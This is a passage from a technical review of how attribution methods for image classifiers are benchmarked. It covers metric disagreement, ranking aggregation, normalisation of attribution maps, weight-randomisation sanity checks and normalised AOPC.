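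Even the choice between a mean and a median can reverse a ranking. The benchmark measures stability by the largest change in a map when the image changes slightly, so lower values are better. In a separate run on 100 images with EfficientViT-B1, Grad-CAM++ was more stable than Grad-CAM by the median (0.71 against 0.89) but far less stable by the mean (276 against 1.49). A single image with a value of about 23,000 accounts for most of the Grad-CAM++ mean.

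### Which differences are larger than chance?

The benchmark's main measure of faithfulness hardly separates the methods. Faithfulness correlation replaces a random set of features, records how far the target score drops, and repeats this with other random sets. It then correlates the drops with the sums of the attribution scores in each set. The average correlations for all methods and networks lie between −0.072 and 0.085.

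The settings make such a result likely. Each set contains 224 features, less than half a percent of a 224 × 224 image, so each replacement changes little. The benchmark also uses only 20 sets per image, and correlations computed from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of about 1/√19 = 0.23. The observed correlations for single images have standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.25, so a single image's result is almost entirely noise. Averaging over 1,000 images reduces the noise to about 0.007, so some differences within one network could be real, but they don't recur across networks.

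The benchmark uses a Friedman test to check for consistent differences between methods. The test ranks the eleven methods from 1 to 11 on each of the eight networks, then averages each method's ranks. If all methods were equally good, every average would be close to 6. The test gives the probability p that chance alone would spread the averages at least as far as observed. Because the benchmark runs the test on five metrics, it multiplies each p by five (a Bonferroni correction). The corrected values are below 0.001 for the pointing game, stability and sparseness. For faithfulness correlation, p is 0.57 even before the correction. For a related measure, faithfulness estimate, the correction raises p from 0.011 to 0.055, so the result is inconclusive.

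A low p indicates that some methods differ, but not which ones. The Nemenyi test gives the smallest gap between two average ranks that counts as significant, which here is 5.34 places, almost half the scale. SmoothGrad has the best average rank in the pointing game, 2.94, but it is significantly ahead of only the plain gradient and gradient times input. Grad-CAM, at 4.06, is well within that gap of SmoothGrad. Eight networks are too few to detect smaller differences, so a non-significant result doesn't show that two methods are equally good. Two of the eight are also different sizes of the same design, so they are not fully independent evidence.

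### What earlier benchmarks found

Weak transfer also occurs with convolutional networks. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared eight methods on six convolutional networks and four image datasets: satellite pictures, food, everyday objects and scenes. The perturbation tests measured how much accuracy fell as pixels were removed, starting once with the highest-scored pixels and once with the lowest-scored. Thirteen combinations of network and dataset, each tested with both orders of removal, gave 26 test cases.

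Duan and colleagues called a rank correlation above 0.8 strong. Method rankings were strongly correlated in only 2 of 18 comparisons between networks on the same dataset, and in 5 of 18 between datasets with the same kind of network. None of the nine comparisons between the two orders of removal reached 0.8. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals, did very well with VGG-19 on everyday objects but came third from last with VGG-19 on food. However, 0.8 is a strict threshold for eight methods, and some of the weaker correlations were between 0.6 and 0.8, so the rankings were not all unrelated.

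Rankings were much steadier within one training run. For a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, the ranking after 200 epochs differed by one change from the rankings after 100 and 150 epochs, and by two changes from the ranking after 50. A developer who continues to train a network may therefore not need to repeat the comparison each time, but should repeat it after switching to a different network.

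*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) reports more consistent rankings. Its benchmark, LATEC, covers 17 methods and 20 metrics on images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, with 7,560 combinations in total. Within each kind of data, rankings mostly held across datasets and architectures, except for LRP and class activation methods such as Grad-CAM. Rankings differed much more between kinds of data.

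LATEC disagrees with the other two benchmarks less than it appears to. The largest reversals in the 2026 results involve Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, which fall under one of LATEC's exceptions, and LATEC did not include linear attention. LATEC also combines many results before comparing rankings, while Duan and colleagues compared single test cases, which vary more than combined results.

The choice of metric can still overturn LATEC's conclusions. LATEC found that Expected Gradients was the best method for faithfulness and stability. This method, also called GradientSHAP, averages Integrated Gradients over many reference inputs. In the 2026 benchmark, it is one of only two methods significantly less stable than RISE. LATEC measured stability on images with six metrics, and Expected Gradients came first on three of them but seventh on the metric that the 2026 benchmark uses.

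### Why do faithfulness metrics disagree?

The faithfulness metrics in LATEC disagree even more. One method, a form of LRP for attention, ranks first of 17 methods on images by three metrics and last by another. For four methods, including occlusion and gradient times input, the metrics agree significantly more than random rankings would in only about 27% of cases.

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, found low correlations between most metrics on eight datasets and concluded that the metrics seem to measure different properties. Methods with coarse maps, such as Grad-CAM and LIME, often did well on metrics where methods with fine maps did badly, and vice versa. In an earlier version of the paper (2022), for example, Grad-CAM beat DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, on most of the selected metrics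 on ImageNet. DeepSHAP was far better on two others. One removes whole segments of the image in order of importance, and the other counts how many pixels the tester must remove before the predicted class changes.

Shanklin and colleagues explain such conflicts by breaking each metric into its parts. A metric compares the original input with a set of altered inputs, defines which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and combines the responses into one number. The metrics differ in all three parts, most visibly in the altered inputs.

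| Metric | Altered inputs | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Larger drops where the attribution scores add up to more |
| Infidelity | Random changes to the features | Attribution scores predict the change in output |
| Comprehensiveness | Top-ranked features removed | Large drop |
| Sufficiency | Only top-ranked features kept | Small drop |
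| Insertion | Top-ranked features restored step by step | High score early on |

An attribution map can predict the effect of small random changes well and still fail to identify a set of features sufficient to support the model's prediction. Shanklin and colleagues therefore argue that metrics disagree mostly because each tests a different claim about the model, rather than because of measurement error. The map itself does not specify which claim is meant.

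Their example is a letter that must give a refused loan applicant two reasons. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 equally, giving the first two factors 2 each, so the letter lists missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. The letter is right if a reason means a share of the responsibility for the score, but it is a poor guide for an applicant who wants to know which entry to check for errors. Which two reasons are better depends on the letter's purpose, so further measurement of the model can't settle it.

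Some disagreement, however, arises because the metrics fail. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues compared nine real methods with three fake ones. One fake method gave random scores, one marked the edges in the image, and one always highlighted the centre. None of them uses the model, so a faithfulness metric should rank all three near the bottom. No faithfulness metric did so for every model and dataset. With ResNet-50, two metrics that remove the top-ranked parts of the image ranked the random method highly. Another metric ranked the centre method best on one dataset and worst on another.

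Random scores do not deserve a good rank under any definition of "faithful". A comparison should therefore include at least one fake map, and a metric that ranks it above real methods should not be used to decide the result.

### Combining many results into one ranking

Duan and colleagues responded to the conflicting rankings with a combined score, Meta-Rank. For each pair of methods p and q, they count the share P of test cases in which p beats q and convert it into log-odds. The difference between the two methods' scores κ should then equal these log-odds:

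κₚ − κ_q = ln(P / (1 − P)).

If method p beats another method in 7 of 10 cases, the difference between their scores should be ln(7/3) = 0.85. Eight methods form 28 pairs, each giving one such equation, and usually no set of eight scores satisfies all 28 exactly. The least-squares fit gives each method the average of its log-odds against all eight methods, with zero for itself.

Gradient times input came first on their leaderboard with a score of 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients with 2.07. The two were nearly level, since a difference of 0.25 corresponds to winning about 56% of the cases. In the 2026 pointing game, gradient times input has the worst average rank of the eleven methods. The rankings are compatible but not interchangeable, because the first leaderboard measures how removing pixels affects convolutional networks and the pointing game measures localisation, mostly on transformers.

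An invented example shows how much the rule for combining results matters. Suppose three methods have the following scores on ten networks, where higher scores are better.

| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on each of six networks | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Score on each of three networks | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Score on one network | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Mean score | 0.572 | 0.589 | 0.630 |
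| Mean rank (lower is better) | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Meta-Rank | 0.42 | 0.45 | −0.87 |

C has the best mean score, A the best mean rank and B the best Meta-Rank. C's lead comes from one network, and it scores slightly below B on the other nine. A comes first on six networks, but only by 0.01, and ranks don't reflect the size of a lead. B does well in Meta-Rank because it beats C on nine of the ten networks. Meta-Rank uses log-odds, which give one-sided results much more weight. Nine wins out of ten count for 2.20, while A's seven wins out of ten against B count for 0.85.

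B's first place also depends on including C. Without C, A beats B on seven of ten networks and wins by both mean rank and Meta-Rank. Adding or dropping a weak method can thus change the order of the two methods above it. If one method wins every case, its log-odds in Meta-Rank are also infinite. Whoever calculates the scores then has to cap the log-odds, and the choice of cap affects the leaderboard.

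A Friedman test on the invented table gives p ≈ 0.15, so the ranks are not good evidence that any of the three methods is better. Reporting the rows separately produces no overall winner, but it is the most useful option for someone who knows which network they have. C is clearly the best choice on the last network, while the choice of method hardly matters on the first six.

The real pointing-game results have the same problem. Grad-CAM has the highest mean score over the eight networks, 0.875 against 0.874 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad has the better mean rank, although Grad-CAM beats it on five of the eight networks. Someone who wants to avoid a very bad result would choose LIME, because its lowest score is 0.80, compared with 0.70 for SmoothGrad and 0.55 for Grad-CAM.

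Klein and colleagues rank the methods separately for each metric and then report the mean, median and standard deviation of the ranks. The LRP variant that comes first on three faithfulness metrics and last on another has a median rank of 6, so without the standard deviation it would seem to be always slightly above average. The mean still depends on which metrics the researcher includes. If five of eleven metrics remove top-ranked features in slightly different ways, that one idea gets almost half the weight in the mean.

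### What a single ranking supports

A ranking from one model and one metric is evidence only about that model, that kind of data and that metric. In the 2026 results, Grad-CAM's highest-scored pixel lay inside the object's box in 98% of the test images for ResNet-50. That isn't enough to call Grad-CAM the most faithful method for ResNet-50, or to expect it to find the object in a network with linear attention.

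Someone who wants to explain a different network has to run a new comparison. Gevaert and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot study, and they used 64 images in their ImageNet example. They first dropped metrics that ranked the methods very differently from image to image, then removed metrics that largely duplicated others. They used the remaining metrics to compare each method with a random map, and the best methods with one another.

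For the final choice between methods, they recommend counting the images on which each one does better, because a method can have a better average while winning on only a small majority of images. They compared DeepSHAP this way with DeepLIFT, which needs less computation and compares the network's activations with those for a single reference input. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better on 60% to 80% of the images by most metrics. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, DeepLIFT did better on most images by almost every metric. Choosing DeepSHAP for a digit classifier because of the ImageNet result would therefore take more computing time and usually produce worse maps.

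## How does normalising the attribution maps change the comparison?

The 2026 benchmark and LATEC both rescaled every attribution map before scoring it, but they treated negative attribution values differently. Such choices can change which feature ranks first. They may also change a method's score, depending on the metric, because each metric uses only some of the information in a map.

### The operations

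Suppose an attribution map gives three features the scores (−4, 0, 2). The first feature lowered the target score by 4, the second had no effect and the third raised the target score by 2. The table shows what the common operations do to this map. In the table, aᵢ is the score of feature i, n is the number of features and "abs" means the absolute value.

| Operation | New score of feature i | (−4, 0, 2) becomes |
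|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | abs(aᵢ) | (4, 0, 2) |
| Positive part | max(aᵢ, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Division by the maximum | aᵢ / largest abs(aⱼ) | (−1, 0, 0.5) |
| Division by the L1 norm | aᵢ / Σ abs(aⱼ) | (−0.67, 0, 0.33) |
| Division by the L2 norm | aᵢ / √(Σ aⱼ²) | (−0.89, 0, 0.45) |
| Division by the root mean square | aᵢ / √(Σ aⱼ² / n) | (−1.55, 0, 0.77) |
| Min-max scaling | (aᵢ − lowest score) / (highest − lowest score) | (0, 0.67, 1) |
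| Percentile clipping | aᵢ, but no lower than one chosen percentile and no higher than another (here the 25th and 75th) | (−2, 0, 1) |
| Ranking | position of aᵢ, counted from the lowest score | (1, 2, 3) |
| Separate scaling | aᵢ / highest score if aᵢ is positive; aᵢ / abs(lowest score) if it is negative | (−1, 0, 1) |

Researchers often combine two operations. Taking absolute values and then applying min-max scaling gives (1, 0, 0.5), so the first feature ranks highest. The third feature ranks highest under min-max scaling alone, which gives (0, 0.67, 1), and under taking the positive part and then dividing by the maximum, which gives (0, 0, 1). Min-max scaling alone also gives the second feature two thirds of the top score, although this feature had no effect on the output. This happens because min-max scaling turns the lowest score into zero, so a score that was originally zero changes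 whenever the lowest score is not zero.

On colour images, signs can disappear earlier, when researchers combine a pixel's three channel scores into one. For channel scores of (3, −3, 0), the average is 0, the largest absolute value is 3 and the L2 norm is 4.2. The way researchers combine the scores can therefore make the same pixel look irrelevant or important before they apply any operation from the table.

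In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) divide attribution maps by their root mean square when measuring distances between them. They prefer it to the standard deviation, which measures the spread around a map's average score. The average has no particular meaning for the methods they study, whereas a score of zero means a feature did not contribute. They also warn against dividing by the maximum, because it depends on a single pixel and varies a lot from map to map.

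A rough calculation supports the warning. If the 50,176 scores in a 224 × 224 map were independent draws from a normal distribution, the maximum would vary between maps with a standard deviation of about 7% of its value, compared with 0.7% for the 99th percentile and 0.3% for the root mean square. Clipping a map at the 99th percentile before dividing by the maximum therefore gives a much steadier scale. But it also gives the top 500 or so pixels the same score, so the scores no longer determine the order in which a perturbation test removes those pixels.

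Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, scaled positive and negative scores separately. They set the weights of an image network by hand, so that the network counts the pixels of each colour and picks the most common colour. Pixels of the winning colour count for the class, pixels of the other foreground colours count against it, and the background has no effect. A correct map therefore has scores of 1, −1 and 0. One of their measures is recall, the share of the correct attribution that a map recovers:

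recall = Σ abs(aⱼ × gⱼ) / Σ abs(gⱼ),

where gⱼ is the correct score. Without scaling, a method with scores above 1 could get a recall above 100%.

To pass this test, a method needed an F1 score of at least 0.5. The F1 score combines recall with precision, which is the share of a map's attribution that falls on relevant pixels. DeepSHAP passed when Zhang and colleagues ignored the signs of the attribution scores. It failed when they tested the positive or the negative scores alone, because it found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Comparing absolute values would hide this error.

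Scaling positive and negative scores separately can exaggerate small effects. If a map's highest score is 100 and its only negative score is −0.01, they become 1 and −1. An outlier can also lower recall. Ten relevant pixels with a score of 1 each give a recall of 100%, but if one of them has a score of 10, scaling reduces the other nine to 0.1 and recall falls to 19%.

### Which metrics does each operation affect?

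An operation can change a metric only if it alters something that the metric uses. In the table, "division" means dividing by the maximum, the L1 or L2 norm, or the root mean square. "Ties" means that the operation affects the metric only by giving equal scores to features that had different ones. The entries assume that the tester ranks features by signed score.

| Metric | Division | Min-max | Absolute value | Positive part | Clipping | Ranking | Separate scaling |
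|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-only perturbation test | No | No | Yes | Ties | Ties | No | No |
| Faithfulness correlation | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Infidelity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Max-sensitivity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sparseness | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SSIM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
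| Cosine similarity | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rank correlation | No | No | Yes | Ties | Ties | No | No |
| Top-k overlap | No | No | Yes | Ties | Ties | No | No |

A perturbation test that uses only the order of the features gives the same result for any two maps with the same order. Taking the positive part gives every feature with a zero or negative score the same score of zero, so the result can change only after the tester has removed every feature with a positive score. Clipping the highest scores distorts the result more because it gives the same score to the features that the tester removes first.

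Dividing every score in a map by the same positive number doesn't change its faithfulness correlation, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Min-max scaling doesn't change it either if every random set contains the same number of features, because the subtraction then shifts each set's total score by the same amount. Infidelity does depend on scale, because it is the average squared difference between the map's predicted change in output and the actual change. Doubling every score in a correct map makes its predictions wrong, unless the tester multiplies the map by a fitted scaling factor before calculating infidelity.

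Sparseness is the Gini index of the absolute scores, which is 0 when all features have equal scores and close to 1 when one feature has nearly the whole total. Replacing scores with ranks makes this metric useless, because every map without ties then contains the numbers from 1 to n, whose Gini index is about 1/3 for large n.

Max-sensitivity, the stability measure in the 2026 benchmark, depends on distances between maps. Taking absolute values can shorten these distances but never lengthen them, so it can make a signed method look more stable than it is. Dividing by the root mean square removes differences in overall size. In the earlier example, doubling the map (3, 10) moved it further than swapping its two scores did. After division by the root mean square, the distance is 0 for the doubling and 1.34 for the swap. The mean squared difference between two maps normalised this way equals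 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so it measures only change in direction.

Cosine similarity is 1 for maps with the same proportions and signs, and −1 for maps with the same proportions and opposite signs. The map (−4, 0, 2) and its opposite (4, 0, −2) have a cosine similarity of −1. Min-max scaling each map changes the similarity to 0.18. Taking absolute values instead changes it to 1, so two maps with opposite signs for both relevant features appear identical.

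SSIM, the structural similarity index, comes from image processing and compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches. Its formula contains fixed constants, so even multiplying both maps by the same number can change the score.

### Two benchmarks with different rules

*Does Explainability Transfer?* takes absolute values and then scales every map to between 0 and 1, because the methods' scores differ widely in scale and only some methods produce signed scores. The metrics should then respond to where the attribution lies rather than to arbitrary differences in scale.

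Klein and colleagues compare all the methods in LATEC on positive scores alone, because neither class activation methods nor attention maps show evidence against a class. They also scale each map separately, because some of their metrics use fixed thresholds. One of these metrics counts the scores above 0.01 in an image map. Attention rollout divides a total of one among about 196 image patches, so without scaling, the average patch would score about 0.005 and fall below the threshold whatever the model does.

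The 2026 rule turns (−4, 0, 2) into (1, 0, 0.5), and LATEC's rule turns it into (0, 0, 1) if the maximum sets the scale. Suppose the original scores are correct, so that removing the first feature alone raises the target score by 4, removing the second leaves it unchanged, and removing the third lowers it by 2. Under the 2026 rule, a deletion test removes the first feature first, and the resulting rise in the target score counts against the map even though the original scores were correct. Faithfulness correlation, calculated on single features, is 1 for the original map, 0.76 under LATEC's rule and −0.65 under the 2026 rule.

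However, losing the signs can't be the main reason why faithfulness correlations in the 2026 benchmark were close to zero, because Grad-CAM's were too, and its maps have no negative scores to lose. The rule does affect how to interpret the benchmark's other results. In the pointing game, for example, a gradient method can score a hit with a pixel that counted strongly against the class.

LATEC handles signs differently for class activation methods on transformers. Klein and colleagues used absolute values of the network's activations there, because the maps would otherwise often have been empty. Grad-CAM's results on transformers and on convolutional networks therefore come from slightly different methods.

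Researchers also need to state when they normalise. Two maps of 224 × 224 scores between 0 and 1 can be at most 224 apart, yet one image in the 2026 benchmark had a max-sensitivity of about 23,000. Either the software recomputed a map without normalising it, or it divided by a number close to zero. Min-max scaling can cause such a division because it divides by the difference between a map's highest and lowest scores, which is zero for a constant map.

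### The weight-randomisation check

Differences between methods are not the only reason why normalisation matters. It can also decide a test that compares a method only with itself.

If an attribution method reflects what a model has learned, its maps should change when someone replaces the model's weights with random numbers. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reported that networks with random weights often produced explanations similar to those of trained networks, both visually and by numerical measures.

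Sundararajan and Taly (2018) blamed Adebayo and colleagues' result on two choices in the analysis: ignoring the signs of the scores and, for Integrated Gradients, including pixels whose score was zero only because of the reference input. With both choices corrected, the Integrated Gradients maps for the trained and the random network were uncorrelated.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Half the pixels in an image are black (value 0) and half are white (value 1). The gradients in the trained network and the random one are unrelated, and positive and negative values are equally common. Gradient times input gives every black pixel a score of zero in both networks. The rank correlation between the two maps is 0 with signed scores, but taking absolute values raises it to 0.86 because the black pixels then fill the bottom half of both rankings. Leaving out the black pixels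 brings it back to 0. Leaving them out would not be enough in a photograph, because the remaining pixels differ in brightness and the brighter ones tend to get larger scores in both networks.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reported results with and without the signs of the attributions. They scaled each map to between −1 and 1 and randomised the network's layers one after another, starting at the output. In a second version they randomised only one layer. They compared the maps from before and after randomisation using rank correlation, SSIM and the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarise the directions of edges. The networks included Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

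The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The maps from these two methods hardly changed no matter how many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a model.

The result for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on the measure. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomised, and SSIM, HOG and the rank correlation of absolute scores stayed high. But the rank correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Similarly, when Adebayo and colleagues compared a normal network with one trained on shuffled labels, the signs changed but the digit remained recognisable.

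SSIM would also have changed the verdict on Grad-CAM, which passes only because Adebayo and colleagues relied on other evidence. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM curve lay close to those of the two failing methods and above those of all the other methods.

Both sides of the 2018 dispute made a correct point. The signed scores of Integrated Gradients depend on the learned weights, but a user who sees only a heatmap of absolute scores may be unable to tell a trained network from a random one. Sundararajan and Taly accepted that more work was needed on how people interpret the difference.

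### Why noisy maps do well in this check

Binder and colleagues found that attribution methods ranked differently on the weight-randomisation check and on a perturbation test. For the perturbation test, they replaced the 30 highest-scored regions of each image with blurred patches, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three convolutional networks. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better on this test than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but these three gradient methods scored better on the weight-randomisation check.

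Part of the explanation lies in the similarity measures. For two patches A and B with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, SSIM is

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If two maps are unrelated, their covariance is zero and the second fraction is almost zero. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps whose covariance is not negative, those with zero covariance have the lowest expected SSIM. They prove the same for rank correlation. The mean squared difference after division by the root mean square also favours unrelated maps, which score about 2 when their average is near zero. The gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to this value in the experiment. Random scores would therefore get an excellent result, and changing the measure or the normalisation doesn't solve the problem.

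Noise can improve a real method's result in the same way. Suppose the correlation between a method's maps before and after randomisation is 0.6. Adding independent noise to both maps, with the same variance as the original scores, lowers the correlation to 0.3. The method now appears much more sensitive to the weights, although it has only become less precise. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, which helps explain why the gradient methods did so well.

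The other part of the explanation is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no set of upper layers can make the grass relevant, so a faithful map must give it a score near zero before and after randomisation. In ResNets, skip connections also carry information past each block of layers unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class logits before and after were still strongly correlated, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

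Strong activations also tend to contribute more than weak ones even after the next layer's weights are randomised. Binder and colleagues give a formula for the probability that a group of weak activations will then contribute more than a group of strong ones. If the groups are the same size and every strong activation is at least ten times every weak one, this probability is at most about 3%. The parts of an image that strongly activate the lower layers will therefore usually dominate the map, whatever the weights in the layers above. Using absolute scores makes the maps from before and after randomisation even more similar, because it hides changes of sign.

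These arguments justify some similarity between the maps, but they do not explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps should stay almost identical when every layer is random. Its good result in the perturbation test is also limited evidence in its favour, because objects matter to most classifiers and a method that traces their edges may do well without using the weights. Stassin and colleagues found that faithfulness metrics do not reliably detect fake maps of this kind.

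Binder and colleagues conclude that the check can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but can't rank the methods that pass. Sarpong and Commey likewise consider the check necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be uninformative.

### Revised versions of the check

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the image. They built images that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, and compared both with a random network. When an image has only one object, a trained network and a random one have much the same thing to respond to. When it has two, a good map should highlight the one that decides the label. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both did this and passed the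 check, so it gave no reason to prefer one method over the other. Guided Backpropagation's failure in 2018 may therefore have depended partly on the images.

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that all the methods that leave the gradient unmodified were sensitive to random weights. When they randomised the last layer of an Inception network, the rank correlation for Integrated Gradients fell to nearly zero and stayed there. This agrees with the signed result from 2018.

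*GNN-VIEW* (2026) adds the input to the comparison. It explains a weather model's forecasts with Integrated Gradients, repeats this with five sets of random weights, and measures how closely the maps from the trained and random models resemble the input data. If both do, their similarity to each other may come from the input alone. The results were stable across 50 randomly chosen forecasts and the 50 with the largest errors.

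The choice of similarity measure still matters in current work. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) proposes an image transformer with built-in explanations and randomises all the model's weights. The table gives the average similarity between the maps before and after randomisation for 28 inputs. Lower values mean a larger change, and two unrelated rankings would have a top-10% overlap of about 0.10.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap |
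|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Attention rollout (adapted) | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Grad-CAM (adapted) | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Built-in explanation | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |

RISE fails almost completely when judged by cosine similarity, but its maps before and after are unrelated by the other two measures. This is probably because RISE gives every patch a positive score of similar size. The maps (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) rank the features in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is 0.99 because all the scores are close to 11. Min-max scaling distorted the signed map (−4, 0, 2), but it is useful here because it removes this shared level and lowers the similarity to 0.20.

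*qZACH-ViT* calls Integrated Gradients the most clearly sensitive method by all of the paper's measures. Its figures support this for cosine similarity, but by top-10% overlap Integrated Gradients changed less than every method except attention rollout. The measures disagreed less in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), where the same maps were more similar by Pearson correlation, which uses the sizes of the scores, than by rank correlation.

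Constant maps need their own rule because the formula for correlation divides by zero when a map is constant, which leaves the result undefined. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises all the convolutional and linear layers of a ResNet-50 and compares maps for 565 images. The random network's output no longer depended on which super-pixels were visible, so LIME gave every super-pixel the same score. The paper sets the correlation to 0 in this case, which gives LIME the best possible result. This is reasonable, since a constant map correctly describes a network that ignores its input, but the value was chosen by convention rather than measured.

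Some results don't depend on the measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three layers of a VGG16 and tests SplitLRP, a variant of LRP. The similarity between the maps before and after randomisation was about 0.99 by HOG and 1.00 by rank correlation. We would expect some similarity because the convolutional layers kept their weights, but values this high mean that the map contains almost no information about the last three layers.

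### When is normalisation justified?

Normalising is most justified when a metric depends on scale and the methods give attributions in different units. Without a common scale, a stability ranking would mostly reflect the difference in units.

The argument against normalising is that the sign and size of the scores can be part of the explanation. Suppose Integrated Gradients gives two features the scores (0.02, −0.01) in one loan application and (0.6, −0.3) in another. The first pair accounts for a change of 0.01 in the predicted probability and the second for a change of 0.3. Dividing each map by its maximum turns both into (1, −0.5), so a negligible effect looks as important as a decisive one. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledged that their scaling hides the total of an Integrated Gradients map, but argued that this doesn't affect how people perceive the picture. That may be true of a heatmap,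 but someone who needs to know how much a factor changed the decision still needs the original scores.

A test that uses only the order of scores needs no rescaling, so removing signs there only adds a distortion. For distances, dividing each map by its root mean square puts methods on a common scale and preserves signs and zeros. It also removes any change in overall size, so the tester should report that change separately. Min-max scaling suits maps without negative scores, especially those whose scores share a high baseline, but should not be applied to signed maps.

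The hardest case is comparing signed methods with methods such as Grad-CAM. Using only the positive values treats them alike but discards evidence against the class, which only the signed methods provide. Taking absolute values keeps this evidence but mixes it with evidence for the class. Researchers can score all methods on the positive values, then score the signed methods again with their signs. The second score is useful because a method can find the right features but be wrong about whether they count for or against the class, as DeepSHAP's result in *AttributionLab* shows.

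## When do the evaluation scores themselves need normalising?

A perturbation test that uses only the order of the features doesn't require rescaled maps, but the range of possible scores still depends on the model. A score of 0.25 can be close to the best any map could get for one model and poor for another. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that comparing these scores across models can lead to false conclusions. They found eleven studies at leading conferences and journals that had made such comparisons.

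### The area over the perturbation curve

The score in question is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). The tester removes the features one after another, records how far the target score has dropped after each removal, and averages the drops:

AOPC = (1/N) × Σᵢ₌₁ᴺ [f(x) − f(x without the first i features)],

where N is the number of features. Comprehensiveness is the AOPC when the features with the highest attribution scores go first, so a higher value is better. Sufficiency is the AOPC when the features with the lowest scores go first. A lower value is better, because removing unimportant features should change little.

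These versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency average over sets of top-ranked features of every size, so the tester doesn't have to choose a size. The versions that Shanklin and colleagues analyse use a single set. The two measures differ only in the order in which features are removed, so the best possible comprehensiveness for an input is also the worst possible sufficiency.

Edin and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two linear models. The first has the weights (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4) and the second has (0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2). For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), both models output 1, and the weights are perfectly faithful attributions. The table shows how much the output drops as features are removed.

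| Features removed | First model, highest first | First model, lowest first | Second model, highest first | Second model, lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, although neither map contains an error. The second model scores higher because it relies mainly on one feature, so its output falls sooner. A wrong map for the second model can also score higher than the perfect map for the first. If the map ranks the fourth feature above the third, the drops are 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and comprehensiveness is 0.775. Relying on few features may be good in a model, but Edin and colleagues argue that researchers should measure it separately.

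Interactions between features also shift the scores. Suppose one model outputs 0.7 if the first or the second feature is present, plus 0.3 if the third or the fourth is present. A second model has the same weights but requires both features of a pair. Comprehensiveness, measured as AOPC, always lies between 0.325 and 0.60 for the "or" model and between 0.65 and 0.925 for the "and" model. The worst possible map for the "and" model therefore scores higher than the best possible map for the "or" model.

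### Normalised AOPC

Edin and colleagues' remedy, Normalized AOPC (NAOPC), places each score within the range that was attainable for that model and input:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit).

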